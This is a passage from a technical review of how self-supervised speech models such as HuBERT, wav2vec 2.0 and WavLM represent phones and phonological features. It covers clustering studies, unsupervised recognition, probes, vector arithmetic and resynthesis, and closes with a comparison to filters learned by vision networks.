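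The repeated clustering matters more than the details of the prediction task. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, trained HuBERT for two rounds with its own objective and for two rounds with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive objective. They measured the canonical correlation of each layer with phoneme, word and speaker identity. With both objectives, the correlation with phonemes dropped sharply after the ninth layer in first-round models but not in second-round models. The peak correlation with words rose from about 0.60 to 0.66 between rounds. Changing the objective made no comparable difference. A wav2vec 2.0 model with as many training steps as two rounds combined behaved like a first-round model, so longer training does not explain the result.

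A third round raised the correlation with words again but left the correlation with phonemes about the same. One might expect the phoneme correlation to keep rising if the procedure were simply converging on phones. The final layers also lost information about the speaker with each round. Huo and Dunbar suggest this is because MFCCs already favour linguistic content over the speaker, and because each training example contains only one voice, so the model never compares speakers directly.

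The MFCC explanation fits poorly with measurements by Sicherman and Adi (2023) in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*. They computed the V-measure (0 to 100) between units and phonemes on TIMIT, and between units and speakers on LibriSpeech.

| Units from | Number of units | Phonemes | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 100 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| HuBERT | 50 | 42.5 | 0.7 |
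| HuBERT | 200 | 46.6 | 2.0 |
| HuBERT | 2,000 | 43.3 | 5.2 |

With the same number of units, MFCC clusters matched speakers about eight times as well as HuBERT clusters, which scored 1.4 with 100 units. HuBERT itself must therefore have discarded most of the speaker information, and the likelier reason is that each example contains a single voice.

Sicherman and Adi attribute the lower phoneme score at 2,000 units to redundancy, meaning that several units stand for the same sound. They are probably right, but the larger set does not carry less information about the phoneme. The score is a V-measure, which penalises splitting a phoneme across several units. If there were 39 equally common phonemes and the model used all its units equally, a perfect set of 50 units would score at most 97 and a perfect set of 2,000 at most 65. On the same assumptions, HuBERT's scores correspond to about 2.3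 bits of information about the phoneme with 50 units and 3.5 bits with 2,000.

Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, extended the comparison to WavLM. They clustered its final layer into 125 or 250 units and compared these with forced alignments of LibriSpeech test recordings. A grid of the probability of each phoneme given each unit shows a clear diagonal. The match was strongest for silence, some vowels and consonants such as [s], [f] and [m]. With 250 units the diagonal remained but became finer.

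A diagonal alone is weak evidence that units match phones, because any clustering produces one when its units are sorted by their most likely phoneme, just as sorting filters by peak frequency always produces a rising curve. Better evidence is that few high probabilities appear away from the diagonal, and that similar sounds share units. The grids have no purity or PNMI scores, so one cannot tell whether WavLM's units match phones better than HuBERT's. The sharing between similar sounds suggests that the units reflect properties such as voicing, which researchers later looked for as directions in the models' vectors.

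### Where units and phones differ

The units outnumber the phones even when the number of clusters is small. Labrak and colleagues measured how evenly a model uses its units with

effective number of units = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

which equals the full number when all units are equally common. For 250 HuBERT clusters on clear recordings it was 91.9% of the maximum, or about 230 units. That is roughly six for each of 39 phonemes. Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, accordingly describe each phonetic category as a distribution over units, with no attempt to find one unit per phone.

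Some of the extra units mark parts of phones. To say [t], a speaker first blocks the air, making almost no sound, and then releases it in a short burst. Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022), in *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, found that HuBERT tends to represent the closure and release of such consonants with a sequence of different units, and concluded that the units correspond to events smaller than a phone. The effect on the score depends on the reference labels. TIMIT's annotators marked closures and releases separately, but the usual reduction to 39 classes merges closures with silence. A forced alignment from a pronouncing dictionary labels the whole [t] as one phone. The same closure unit can therefore count as silence in one study and as part of [t] in another.

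The sound of a unit also depends on its neighbours. Sicherman and Adi tested this by turning units back into speech without a neural network. They stored one piece of recorded sound for each unit, joined the pieces, and measured the character error rate of a recogniser on the result. The error was 57.5% with 100 HuBERT units and 19.9% with 200. When they stored a separate piece for each combination of a unit with the units before and after it, the error with 100 units fell to 6.3%, close to the 4.4% of a neural speech generator. Part of the improvement may come from smoother joins, but context would matter much less if each unit stood for one fixed sound.

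Sicherman and Adi infer that the same phoneme receives different units in different contexts. This is plausible, since the tongue is already moving towards the next sound and a vowel after [b] differs physically from one after [g]. Their experiment shows that the same unit covers sounds that differ with context, which is a slightly different finding, though both probably happen.

They also tried to merge redundant clusters, starting from 2,000. They converted speech into units, generated speech from those units, and converted it back into units. Units that were often swapped for each other in this process were likely to be near-duplicates, so the method merged them first. With 200 final units, the across-speaker ABX error was 6.07%, compared with 7.49% for ordinary k-means. Merging by distance alone gave 6.46%, so most of the gain came from starting with many clusters and combining them.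 Some of the extra clusters are evidently artifacts of k-means rather than finer distinctions between speech sounds.

HuBERT units also carry information about the speaker, whereas a phoneme is by definition the same whoever says it. A single unit is almost useless for telling who is talking, as the low V-measure shows, but a sequence of units is informative. A small network given only an utterance's units identified the speaker 30% of the time with 50 units and 65% of the time with 200. The ABX error was also higher across speakers than within them (7.5% against 5.8% with 200 units).

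The units also differ from phones in timing, because the models produce an output every 20 ms while phones vary in length. The 3.15 hours of TIMIT speech in one common training setup contain about 140,000 phonemes, so the average phoneme lasts 81 ms, or about four steps. Some phones last much longer, and the burst of a [t] can fit in a single step. Researchers usually collapse repeats, so the sequence 12, 12, 25, 31, 31, 31 becomes 12, 25, 31, and they store the durations separately. The collapsed units match phones only if the unit stays the same throughout each phone.

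In *Unsupervised Speech Recognition*, Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2021) grouped wav2vec 2.0 vectors into 128 clusters, placed a boundary wherever the cluster changed, and compared these boundaries with those marked by TIMIT's annotators, allowing an error of 20 ms. They report a precision (the share of predicted boundaries that are real) of 93.5% and a recall (the share of real boundaries found) of 37.9%. These labels seem to be swapped, because they also describe the segments as much finer than phones. If so, the clusters change at nearly every real phone boundary and about 1.5 more times within the average phone, giving roughly 2.5 segments per phone.

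### Recognition without paired transcripts

A more practical test is whether a system can learn to transcribe speech from the model's vectors and unrelated text, without recordings paired with transcripts. Baevski and colleagues built such a system, wav2vec-U. It works a little like solving a substitution cipher, where one can work out what the symbols mean from how often they occur and which ones follow each other.

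The system takes vectors from one layer of wav2vec 2.0 and uses the 128 clusters to cut the speech into segments. It averages the vectors within each segment, reduces each average to 512 numbers, and then averages neighbouring pairs. A small network, the generator, assigns a phoneme to each speech segment. A pronunciation tool converts sentences of text into phonemes and adds markers for silence. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these text sequences from the generator's output, while the generator learns to produce sequences that the discriminator classifies as real text. Extra terms in the training objective encourage the generator to assign similar phonemes to neighbouring segments and to use the whole phoneme set.

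After this stage, a language model that scores short word sequences helps turn the phonemes into words. The word error rate on the harder LibriSpeech test set was 18.0%. Baevski and colleagues then used the system's own transcripts to train a conventional recogniser, whose transcripts they used to fine-tune wav2vec 2.0. This cut the error to 6.5%, and a stronger language model cut it to 5.9%. Zeghidour and colleagues' 2018 recogniser, trained with transcripts, had a much higher error of 10.5%, but wav2vec 2.0 reached 3.3% when fine-tuned on 960 transcribed hours.

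The generator has only about 90,000 weights in a single convolutional layer, and training never changes the vectors it receives, so wav2vec 2.0 must do most of the phoneme separation. Earlier systems that used traditional speech features did much worse. On TIMIT, one with the same kind of adversarial training had a phoneme error rate of 48.6%, compared with 16.6% for wav2vec-U before self-training. Using far less data made little difference to wav2vec-U. Its phoneme error rate on LibriSpeech was 21.2% with 9.6 hours of speech and 3,000 sentences of text, and 21.4% with 960 hours and 31 million sentences.

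This is good evidence that the vectors contain phoneme information in an accessible form, but weaker evidence about the discrete units, because the clusters only supply boundaries and the generator does not receive the cluster numbers. The exact number of clusters matters little, with phoneme error rates of 23.1%, 21.4% and 22.3% for 64, 128 and 256 clusters. The boundaries are essential, however, since no training run without the clustering step got below a 40% phoneme error rate. A fixed 20 ms step is evidently a poor match for text, in which every phoneme counts once however long it lasts.

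The system also relies heavily on human knowledge of the language. Its set of 39 English phonemes comes from a pronouncing dictionary, so it learns which sounds belong to which phonemes but not how many phonemes there are. The dictionary and language model also restrict the output to real words and likely sentences. Even the choice of layer used labelled speech. Baevski and colleagues trained a phoneme recogniser on each of the 24 Transformer layers and picked the fifteenth, which had the lowest error (7.5%). Most of the first ten layers and the last few did very poorly. Baevski and colleagues suggest that the top layers are too specialised in predicting 25 ms targets, which are shorter than most phonemes.

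How closely the text matches the speech also affects the results. The best TIMIT result, a phoneme error rate of 11.3%, used the transcripts of the training recordings as text, without telling the system which transcript belonged to which recording. With text from other sentences, the error rate was 18.6%. The two experiments divided the corpus differently, so not all of the gap is due to the text. The LibriSpeech results are a fairer test because Baevski and colleagues removed books that overlapped with the speech from the text. The word error rate averaged 18.6% on six other European languages, compared with 10.0% for systems trained on transcripts, and was 32.2% on Swahili.

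Later work questions whether speech recognition needs phonemes. *Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition Without Pronunciation Models* (2024) notes that all earlier unsupervised recognisers had relied on phoneme-level segments and text, and proposes matching speech directly to whole words. In *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that phone-based systems struggle where phoneme boundaries are ambiguous, and use syllables instead. Their system needs neither a pronunciation tool nor adversarial training, which they describe as unstable. It achieves a relative reduction of up to 40% in character error rate on LibriSpeech, and also works on languages that were particularly difficult for earlier methods.

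The syllable results make wav2vec-U's success weaker evidence for phones in particular, because speech has regular structure at several levels and a system can align speech with text at more than one of them. If a model's vectors support syllables at least as well as phonemes, good phoneme recognition shows that phonemes can be recovered from the vectors, but not that the model itself divides speech into phonemes.

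## Probes and interventions: phonological features inside the models

The clustering studies gave each 20 ms of speech a single label, but the vector behind each label has 768 numbers in the smaller models and 1,024 in the larger ones, so it can hold much more than the identity of one phone. Researchers have examined these vectors by training small classifiers on them, adding and subtracting them, and altering them to see what changes. The results suggest that the models represent speech sounds by shared properties, such as voicing and nasality, more than as a list of separate phones. It is much less clear whether the models rely on this representation.

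### What a probe can and cannot show

In the method that Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*, a researcher freezes the model, collects its vectors for labelled examples, and trains a classifier to predict a property of the input from them. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(W · h + b)

where h is the model's vector, W and b are the only numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the result into a class. If the probe does well on new examples, the vectors contain the property in a form that weighted sums can recover.

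Ji, Patel and Scharenborg (2022), in *Predicting within and across language phoneme recognition performance*, trained linear probes on TIMIT for seven properties of speech sounds. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over classes, for three of them.

| Property | MFCC | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.921 |
| Manner (how the mouth obstructs the air) | 0.666 | 0.782 | 0.842 |
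| Place (where the mouth obstructs the air) | 0.376 | 0.715 | 0.840 |

MFCCs almost match the models on voicing but do badly on place, probably because voicing adds low-frequency energy within a single window, while the place of a stop shows mainly in how the resonances of the mouth move into the next vowel. The MFCC probe received five windows at a time, while the two models can use the whole utterance. The gap on place was also wide in Mboshi, a Bantu language absent from the models' training data (0.496 for MFCCs, 0.786 for HuBERT).

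A large network with random weights could also produce such scores, because it already spreads sounds over many dimensions, which makes them easier to separate. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) therefore conclude in *Analyzing analytical methods*, a study of probes for phonology, that researchers need to report results for untrained networks as well. Ji and colleagues compared the models only with MFCCs.

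*Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) tests whether HuBERT represents phonemes or only phones. English speakers release a puff of air after the [p] in "peak" but not in "speak", where the [p] sounds much like the first consonant of "beak". A phonetic probe has to group the [p] of "speak" with the first consonant of "beak", while a phonemic probe has to group it with the [p] of "peak". The phonemic probe could succeed just by detecting the [s], so Martin and colleagues added a control class of other sounds that follow an [s].

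HuBERT's vectors supported both groupings almost perfectly, but so did those of a HuBERT trained on non-speech sounds. The untrained network did worse, though still better than chance. When Martin and colleagues reduced each vector to its few most important dimensions (16 for HuBERT), the speech-trained model was clearly the best. In its last convolutional and first Transformer layers, it did better on phonemes than on phones.

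The untrained network and the one trained on other sounds also did better on phonemes than on phones, so this result may not be evidence for phonemes. Neither network had been trained on English, so something in the recordings must have made the phonemic grouping easier. Martin and colleagues suggest that the database's only speaker may pronounce the stops in "speak" and "beak" less alike than expected.

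More generally, the probe might learn the property from the labels by itself, which *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes as a particular risk with large probes. Keeping the probe linear reduces this risk but doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a vector can carry leftover information that later layers never use.

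Something like this happens in audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings. According to *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a classifier could recover categories of prosody, the melody and emphasis of speech, from a late layer of four such models, but their answers expressed only part of that information. Adding a direction for one category to that layer shifted the answers, as did swapping in the vector from another recording. These interventions showed what a probe alone could not, that the layer can influence the answer even though the models make too little use of it.

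### Which layers hold phones

Pasad and colleagues, who compared wav2vec 2.0 with mel features as described earlier, also measured how well its Transformer layers encode phones and words. For each phone, they averaged the vectors over its middle third, grouped the averages into 500 clusters, and measured the mutual information between cluster and phone. This peaked around layers 6 and 7 in the 12-layer model. In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours, it peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. In that model, word identity was strongest in layers 12 to 18, and word meaning, measured by correlation with vectors learned from text, was strongest in layers 14 to 16.

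The dip between the two phone peaks occurs in the layers that hold the most information about words. It did not appear in a model of the same size trained on 960 hours, so it seems to come from training on more speech. The model may still retain the phone information at the dip, because the Transformer can move it to other time steps and the measurement covers only the steps that belong to the phone.

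The vectors in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 become more like the model's input again. This fits the training task, in which the output has to match a codebook entry derived from the feature encoder. Pasad and colleagues extended the comparison to eleven models and found that phone information peaked in the middle layers of models trained on this task. It peaked nearer the top of HuBERT and WavLM, which are trained to predict cluster labels taken from a deep layer. In an untrained network, the vectors hardly changed from layer to layer.

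These correlations predicted fairly well which layers would be useful for other tasks, with some exceptions. Layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model had a correlation of 0.6 with phone labels, yet recognisers trained on those layers failed to learn. The final layers became better at identifying words after fine-tuning on transcribed speech, so the best layer for phones in a pre-trained model may not be the best one in the fine-tuned recogniser.

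### Sound and meaning

The vectors appear to reflect how words sound more than what they mean. Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "mind" and "mound", with pairs of near-synonyms. In every layer of all six models they tested, the vectors were closer together for similar-sounding words than for synonyms, and closer for synonyms than for random pairs.

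One of the tasks that researchers have used as evidence that speech models understand meaning can be solved by recognising words, which a model could do from their phones. The task is to identify which command a speaker is giving. Frozen speech models were more than 99% accurate, but a simple classifier given only word counts was 100% accurate on the standard test.

Distance depends on every dimension, though, and Huo and Dunbar (2026) object in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* that unrelated dimensions can drown out information that a few dimensions represent very well. They subtracted from each vector roughly the average vector of its phoneme. In HuBERT's ninth layer, this cut the accuracy of a linear phoneme probe from 86% to 28% but barely affected a linear word probe, which was just over 90% accurate. Subtracting the average for each sequence of three phonemes substantially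 lowered word accuracy for words of three to six phonemes, but accuracy stayed well above the 50% from guessing the most common word for each sequence.

The vectors therefore encode word identity partly independently of the local phones. The size of the effect is less certain, because the probe classified single time steps and Huo and Dunbar do not report whether steps from the same spoken word could appear in both the training and test data. If they did, the probe could have recognised the recording rather than the word.

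### Phonological vector arithmetic

How a model represents the relations between phones is more informative than whether it represents phones at all. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that with word vectors learned from text, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same arithmetic works for speech sounds. [b] and [d] are voiced, and [p] and [t] are their voiceless counterparts. If voicing is a fixed direction in the model's space, then [d] minus [t] should give that direction, and adding it to [p] should give something close to [b].

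Choi and colleagues looked for quadruplets of phones in which the feature difference between the first two equals the difference between the last two. They took the features from PanPhon, a database that marks each phone as having a feature, lacking it, or being a sound to which the feature does not apply. After leaving out phones with fewer than 50 examples, they had 236 quadruplets from TIMIT and 468 from VoxAngeles, a collection of recordings in 95 languages other than English. The quadruplets covered 19 features.

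For each quadruplet they drew random examples of the four phones, took each example's vector r (the average over its time steps), and computed average cosine similarities. A quadruplet counts as a success if

mean cos(r_b, r_x) < mean cos(r_b, r_p + r_d − r_t) < mean cos(r_b, r′_b)

Here x is a random phone other than [b], and r′_b is another example of [b]. The calculated [b] must be closer to real examples of [b] than other phones are, but not as close as real examples are to each other, and the 99% confidence intervals must not overlap. The table gives the share of successes. The three speech models were all trained only on English, and their figures come from the best of 25 layers.

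| Vectors | English (236) | 95 other languages (468) |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Log-mel | 0% | 0% |

WavLM's score on the other languages is the most impressive, because 316 of the 468 quadruplets contain at least one phone absent from the English data. HuBERT's score fell by half on these languages. WavLM was trained on spontaneous as well as read speech, and partly to remove noise, but the experiment cannot show whether either explains the difference.

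The criterion is easier to meet than the equation in the title suggests. The right-hand inequality should nearly always hold, because a sum of three examples varies more than a single example does. The left-hand one compares the result with an average over phones that includes vowels. [p] and [d] are already much more like [b] than most phones are, so the result can pass even if the arithmetic is inaccurate. Vectors that ignored voicing could pass too, because [d] and [t] would be identical and cancel, leaving [p], which would be identical to [b].

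A second test in the paper avoids this problem by measuring whether the difference [b] minus [p] is more like [d] minus [t] than like a mismatched difference. The speech models again did better than MFCCs and log-mel features, though fewer quadruplets were suitable for this test (36 for English and 112 for the other languages). Scores usually peaked in the middle layers, whereas HuBERT and WavLM had peaked in the last layer under the first criterion, so which layer appears to represent features best depends on the measure.

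The low scores for the engineered features also depend on the method. To get a phone's vector, Choi and colleagues processed the whole recording and cut out the relevant time steps. When they cut out the sound first and processed it alone, MFCCs succeeded on 67% of the English quadruplets and 50% of those from other languages. MFCCs thus scored higher than wav2vec 2.0 on both sets and higher than HuBERT on the other languages. They suspect that the cause is the change in how the method normalises loudness.

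MFCCs also come from log-mel features, so they cannot contain anything about the sound that log-mel lacks. The scores of 0%, 19% and 67% therefore reflect how the values in each representation are arranged and compared. In the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, so every similarity is close to 1. This probably accounts for some of its low score.

Cutting out the sound first had the opposite effect on the speech models, lowering their scores. The arithmetic works better when the model's input includes the surrounding speech. WavLM's results are also consistent with this. Vowel quadruplets did best in the first ten layers, while quadruplets of consonants from the other languages did best between layers 10 and 20, leaving aside the last layer, where both peak. The cues to a consonant often lie partly in the neighbouring sounds, so the model may need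 more layers to gather them.

Choi and colleagues compared a multilingual model with two versions fine-tuned to recognise phones. The fine-tuned models had more successful analogies in nearly every layer.

### Altering the vectors and turning them back into sound

The same study moved from measuring directions to changing them. For each of eight features, Choi and colleagues computed the average vector of the phones that have it minus the average vector of those that lack it. They then picked a phone in a recording, added a multiple of this difference v to the vectors in WavLM's last layer,

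r̃ = r + λv

and turned the altered vectors back into sound. This last step needs a vocoder, a separate network that they had trained to reconstruct speech from WavLM's vectors. With λ = 1 the change equals the average difference between, say, voiced and voiceless consonants. They tried values from −5 to 5 on 3,000 recordings.

The sound changed in the expected direction for all eight features. Adding the voicing vector shifted energy towards low frequencies, as vibrating vocal folds do. In an example with [b], larger values of λ made voicing start earlier, until it extended into the silent closure before the release, and negative values delayed it. The change was gradual rather than a switch from [p] to [b]. Adding the lip-rounding vector to the vowel [i] lowered its resonances, as rounding the lips does, although English has no rounded version of that vowel. The evidence comes from acoustic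 measurements and spectrograms, not listeners' judgements.

The vectors came from averages over many phones. Choi and colleagues found that the difference between just two phones had a cosine similarity of only around 0.5 with the full vector, whereas 256 random examples on each side reproduced it almost exactly. The equation with four phones is therefore a simplification, because the direction is clear only in averages.

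Resynthesis is stronger evidence than a probe because it tests the effect of changing the vector. But the effect occurs in the vocoder, a network trained to turn WavLM's vectors into speech. The vocoder has learned to treat this direction as voicing, which does not show that WavLM does. The edit is in the last layer, so none of WavLM's Transformer layers come after it. Choi and colleagues also point out that they used a single vocoder, whose quirks could explain some of the behaviour.

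A stricter test would edit a vector inside a network and check the output of the network's own later layers. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) describes such a test on networks that repeat words. The researchers alter the encoder's state so that it should represent the same word with one phoneme replaced, then check whether the frozen decoder produces the new sequence. They edit real words into invented ones and invented words into real ones. An equivalent test for speech recognition would add the voicing vector to a middle layer of a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and check whether "pat" becomes "bat" in the transcript.

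Removing a feature is another way to test whether a model depends on it, but the same information often occurs in more than one place. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for the part of HuBERT's representation space that encodes phones. The directions used by an ordinary linear classifier kept nearly all the phone information, but after the researchers removed these directions, a new classifier could still identify phones well from what was left. A recogniser that worked normally after such a removal might be using the phone information that remained.

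The best of the five methods found a set of directions in HuBERT's space that held most of the phone information, with much less left outside it. This set overlapped little with the directions that identify the speaker, so a phone's position in the space is largely separate from the speaker's voice, unlike in a log-mel spectrogram.

*AudioSAE* (2026) found similar redundancy with a different technique, which breaks a model's vectors into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. One system stopped recognizing the spoken letter "A" only after 1,152 features, about 19% of the total, were removed. It kept recognizing the other vowels until more than 27% were removed, so some of the features were specific to "A".

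### The previous and next phones in the same vector

The arithmetic works better with context, and a follow-up study suggests why. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used single vectors from the middle of each phone instead of averages. The analogies worked about as well with these vectors as with the averages, and often better. The same vectors also worked for analogies about neighboring phones. For example, one can calculate from the middle of a vowel whether the consonant before it was voiced.

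The model must then keep the phones apart. Suppose it used one voicing direction for all positions. A vector with a strong voicing component could mean that the current phone is voiced, or the previous one, or both. Choi and colleagues computed a separate voicing vector for each position, such as

v₋₁ = mean(r, previous phone voiced) − mean(r, previous phone voiceless)

and found that the vectors for different positions were nearly at right angles. Adding one of them to r therefore hardly changes the reading for the others.

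Two random vectors with 1,024 numbers typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so right angles alone are not surprising. The identical internal arrangement of each position is more informative. At every position from two phones back to two phones ahead, the vectors for high and low vowels pointed in opposite directions, and those for nasality and voicing were similar. The vectors became shorter with distance from the current phone. Analogies about phones two places away almost always failed, possibly because the nearer phones obscured them.

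Overlap between neighbouring sounds could explain part of this, but probably not all of it, because MFCC and log-mel vectors supported the analogies only near the middle of the phone. The models' training task probably also contributes, because the phones on either side of a gap help to fill it in.

The positions are also relative to phones rather than to fixed time steps. Choi and colleagues examined boundaries where a voiced phone follows a voiceless one. Before the boundary, the vectors aligned more with "the next phone is voiced", and after it they aligned more with "the current phone is voiced". On average, the two alignments crossed at the boundary that TIMIT's annotators had marked. Because this result averages many boundaries and the vectors came from the same recordings, it is weak evidence of how precisely the model tracks any single boundary.

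These results help explain why clustering gives each phone several units. K-means groups whole vectors, and part of each vector encodes the neighbouring phone, so a [t] after [s] has a different vector from a [t] after a vowel.

### Recognising phones from the directions

If features really are directions, it should be possible to read phones off them with almost no training. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*. For every time step and feature they calculate

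m = 4 · (r·v − a)/d

where r·v measures how far the vector r extends along the feature's direction v. The constants a and d are the midpoint and the distance between the average values of r·v for phones with and without the feature. An average voiced phone therefore scores 2 for voicing, and an average phone without voicing scores −2.

To recognise a phone, the system converts the scores to values between 0 and 1 and picks the phone in PanPhon whose features have the highest average. It places boundaries where the scores change abruptly. It also uses the direction for the previous phone and changes in a log-mel spectrogram, each of which improved the boundaries slightly. Nothing in the system requires gradient descent.

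The researchers derived the directions from WavLM's last layer, using labelled TIMIT recordings. The table compares the system with two versions of WavLM that they fine-tuned on the same recordings. They trained the first on phone sequences without timing and the second on a phone label at each time step. The error rate counts wrong features rather than whole phones, so confusing [b] with [p] adds less to it than confusing [b] with [s]. A perfect boundary score is 100.

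| System | Error, English | Error, 95 languages | Boundaries, English | Boundaries, 95 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sequences | 7.2 | 22.4 | 70.6 | 49.2 |
| Fine-tuned on each time step | 8.7 | 40.2 | 89.6 | 63.0 |
| Feature directions | 22.9 | 24.3 | 80.0 | 75.1 |

On English, the directions are much less accurate at naming phones than the fine-tuned models. On the other languages, they nearly match the better fine-tuned model and are the best at finding boundaries. They do almost as well with 18 recordings as with the whole training set of 4,620. Those 18 recordings contain less than a minute of speech, too little for the system to have learned the task by itself, which is the usual worry about probes, so the phone information must come from WavLM.

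Most of the errors in naming phones come from the boundaries. When Bharadwaj and colleagues supplied the true boundaries, the error rate fell to 11.1 on English and 8.4 on the other languages. In this setting, the error rate was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for phones that do not. The scoring favours this approach somewhat, because it gives partial credit based on the same PanPhon features that the system uses.

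How well the method works also depends on the model and layer. The last layer of WavLM gave the best boundaries in both English and the other languages. A multilingual model did not reliably outperform wav2vec 2.0, so training on more languages is not enough to produce clearer directions.

### Features or a list of phones

The analogies for the 95 languages, the rounded [i] and the low error on unfamiliar phones all fit the view of phones as bundles of features. They contradict the view that the models store phones as separate items, because a direction learned from English could not then help with a sound that English lacks. The overlaps between the directions also make phonetic sense. For example, the nasal and voicing directions are similar, and nasals are voiced.

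Engineered features contain much of the same acoustic information, and recognisers that take log-mel input can learn to extract it, but engineered features do not arrange it in a way that makes phonological features easy to read and change. MFCCs passed 67% of the English analogies under the most favourable conditions, but when Choi and colleagues added feature vectors to MFCCs and resynthesised the speech, the measurements hardly responded to λ. The similarities between MFCC vectors were also all close to 1, which left little room to separate phones. The vocoder may account for part of the resynthesis failure, since only one type was used.

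It is less certain that the directions are phonological features in the linguist's sense. Choi and colleagues tested only PanPhon's set of features, and they acknowledge that the vectors may capture consistent phonetic differences rather than the classes that languages use in their sound patterns. The vectors for lip rounding support that reading, because they differ between English and the other languages, whereas a yes-or-no phonological feature would be the same in both. In English speech, rounding mostly lowers the second and third resonances of the vocal tract, and the vector computed from English mostly changed those two. The vector computed from the other languages mostly changed the first and second, which matches how rounded vowels differ from unrounded ones in those recordings.

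## Comparison with vision networks, human listeners and the auditory brain

The best-known learned filters that resemble both hand-built filters and cells in the brain come from networks trained on images. People often treat the band-pass filters in speech networks as the equivalent in sound. The parallel holds fairly well for the filters' shape but less well for their spacing. Researchers have also compared the deeper layers of speech models with human listeners and with recordings from the auditory brain.

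### Filters in the visual cortex and in image networks

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in the visual cortex of cats respond only to a bar or edge at a particular place and angle. Gabor functions, which also define LEAF's filters, describe these cells well. In an image, a Gabor function is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

g(x, y) = e^(−(u² + γ²v²)/2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ)

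Here u = x cos θ + y sin θ measures distance across the stripes and v = y cos θ − x sin θ measures distance along them. The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes, λ is the distance from one stripe to the next, and σ and γ set the size and shape of the patch. Engineers built banks of these filters by hand for tasks such as recognising textures and characters. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) replaces a network's learned kernels with such a bank, its filters set at equally spaced angles.

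In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field derived similar filters from photographs of natural scenes. They described each small patch of an image as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ and minimised

Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + c · Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the image I, and the second penalises activity, so only a few of the weights aᵢ are large for any one patch. The learned patterns were small, striped and tuned to particular angles, like Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Smith and Lewicki's spike code for sound uses much the same idea.

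AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, learned its filters while being trained to name objects. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, which started from random weights. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes the trained filters as blobs and as edges and bars of various sizes and angles. The layer was split evenly between two processors. The filters on one became specialised for colour, and those on the other became insensitive to it. AlexNet's designers reported that this happened in every run, whatever the starting weights.

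Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, note that Gabor-like filters and colour blobs appear in networks trained to classify images, to model the probability of images, and to find sparse codes for them. They say this result is so common that researchers who get anything else suspect a software bug.

They also measured how general the early layers are. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. With one or two copied layers, accuracy was almost the same as the 62.5% reached by a network trained entirely on that half. It fell slightly with three and clearly with four or more. Specialisation explains only part of that loss. Accuracy also dropped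 when they froze the first three to five layers of a network and retrained the rest on the same classes, because the upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones.

The experiment shows that the first layer is useful for new classes, but both halves came from the same collection of photographs. Evidence that the filters recur across quite different training objectives comes from the earlier networks that Yosinski and colleagues cite. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) lists further studies with the same conclusion, including one that found that early filters are similar across networks while deeper ones specialise in their training images.

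### Speech and vision point by point

The table sets these findings beside the evidence on speech.

| Point of comparison | Vision | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Free filters from a random start | Gabor-like stripes and colour blobs | Mostly band-pass, with varying spacing |
| Other training objectives | Same kinds of filter | Band-pass shape recurs, spacing changes with the task |
| Match to biology | Cells in the visual cortex | Tuning of the cat's auditory nerve, for filters from efficient coding |
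| Match to the engineered design | Close in shape | Close in shape, rough in spacing |
| Engineered version today | Rare as an input stage | Log-mel is the usual input |

Vision networks look more impressive than speech models partly because they are held to a lower standard. A filter counts as Gabor-like if it has a few stripes at some angle, and the angles and stripe widths of the whole set don't have to follow a formula. The mel claim is stricter because it requires the filters to be spread over the frequency range according to the mel scale. It is fairer to compare Gabor-like filters with band-pass filters, and on that comparison speech models do nearly as well.

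In both fields, some networks cannot learn the familiar filters in their first layer because their designers chose kernels that are too small. Many later image networks begin with kernels of 3 × 3 pixels, which cannot hold several stripes, and the ten-sample kernels of wav2vec 2.0 are too short to pick out a mel band.

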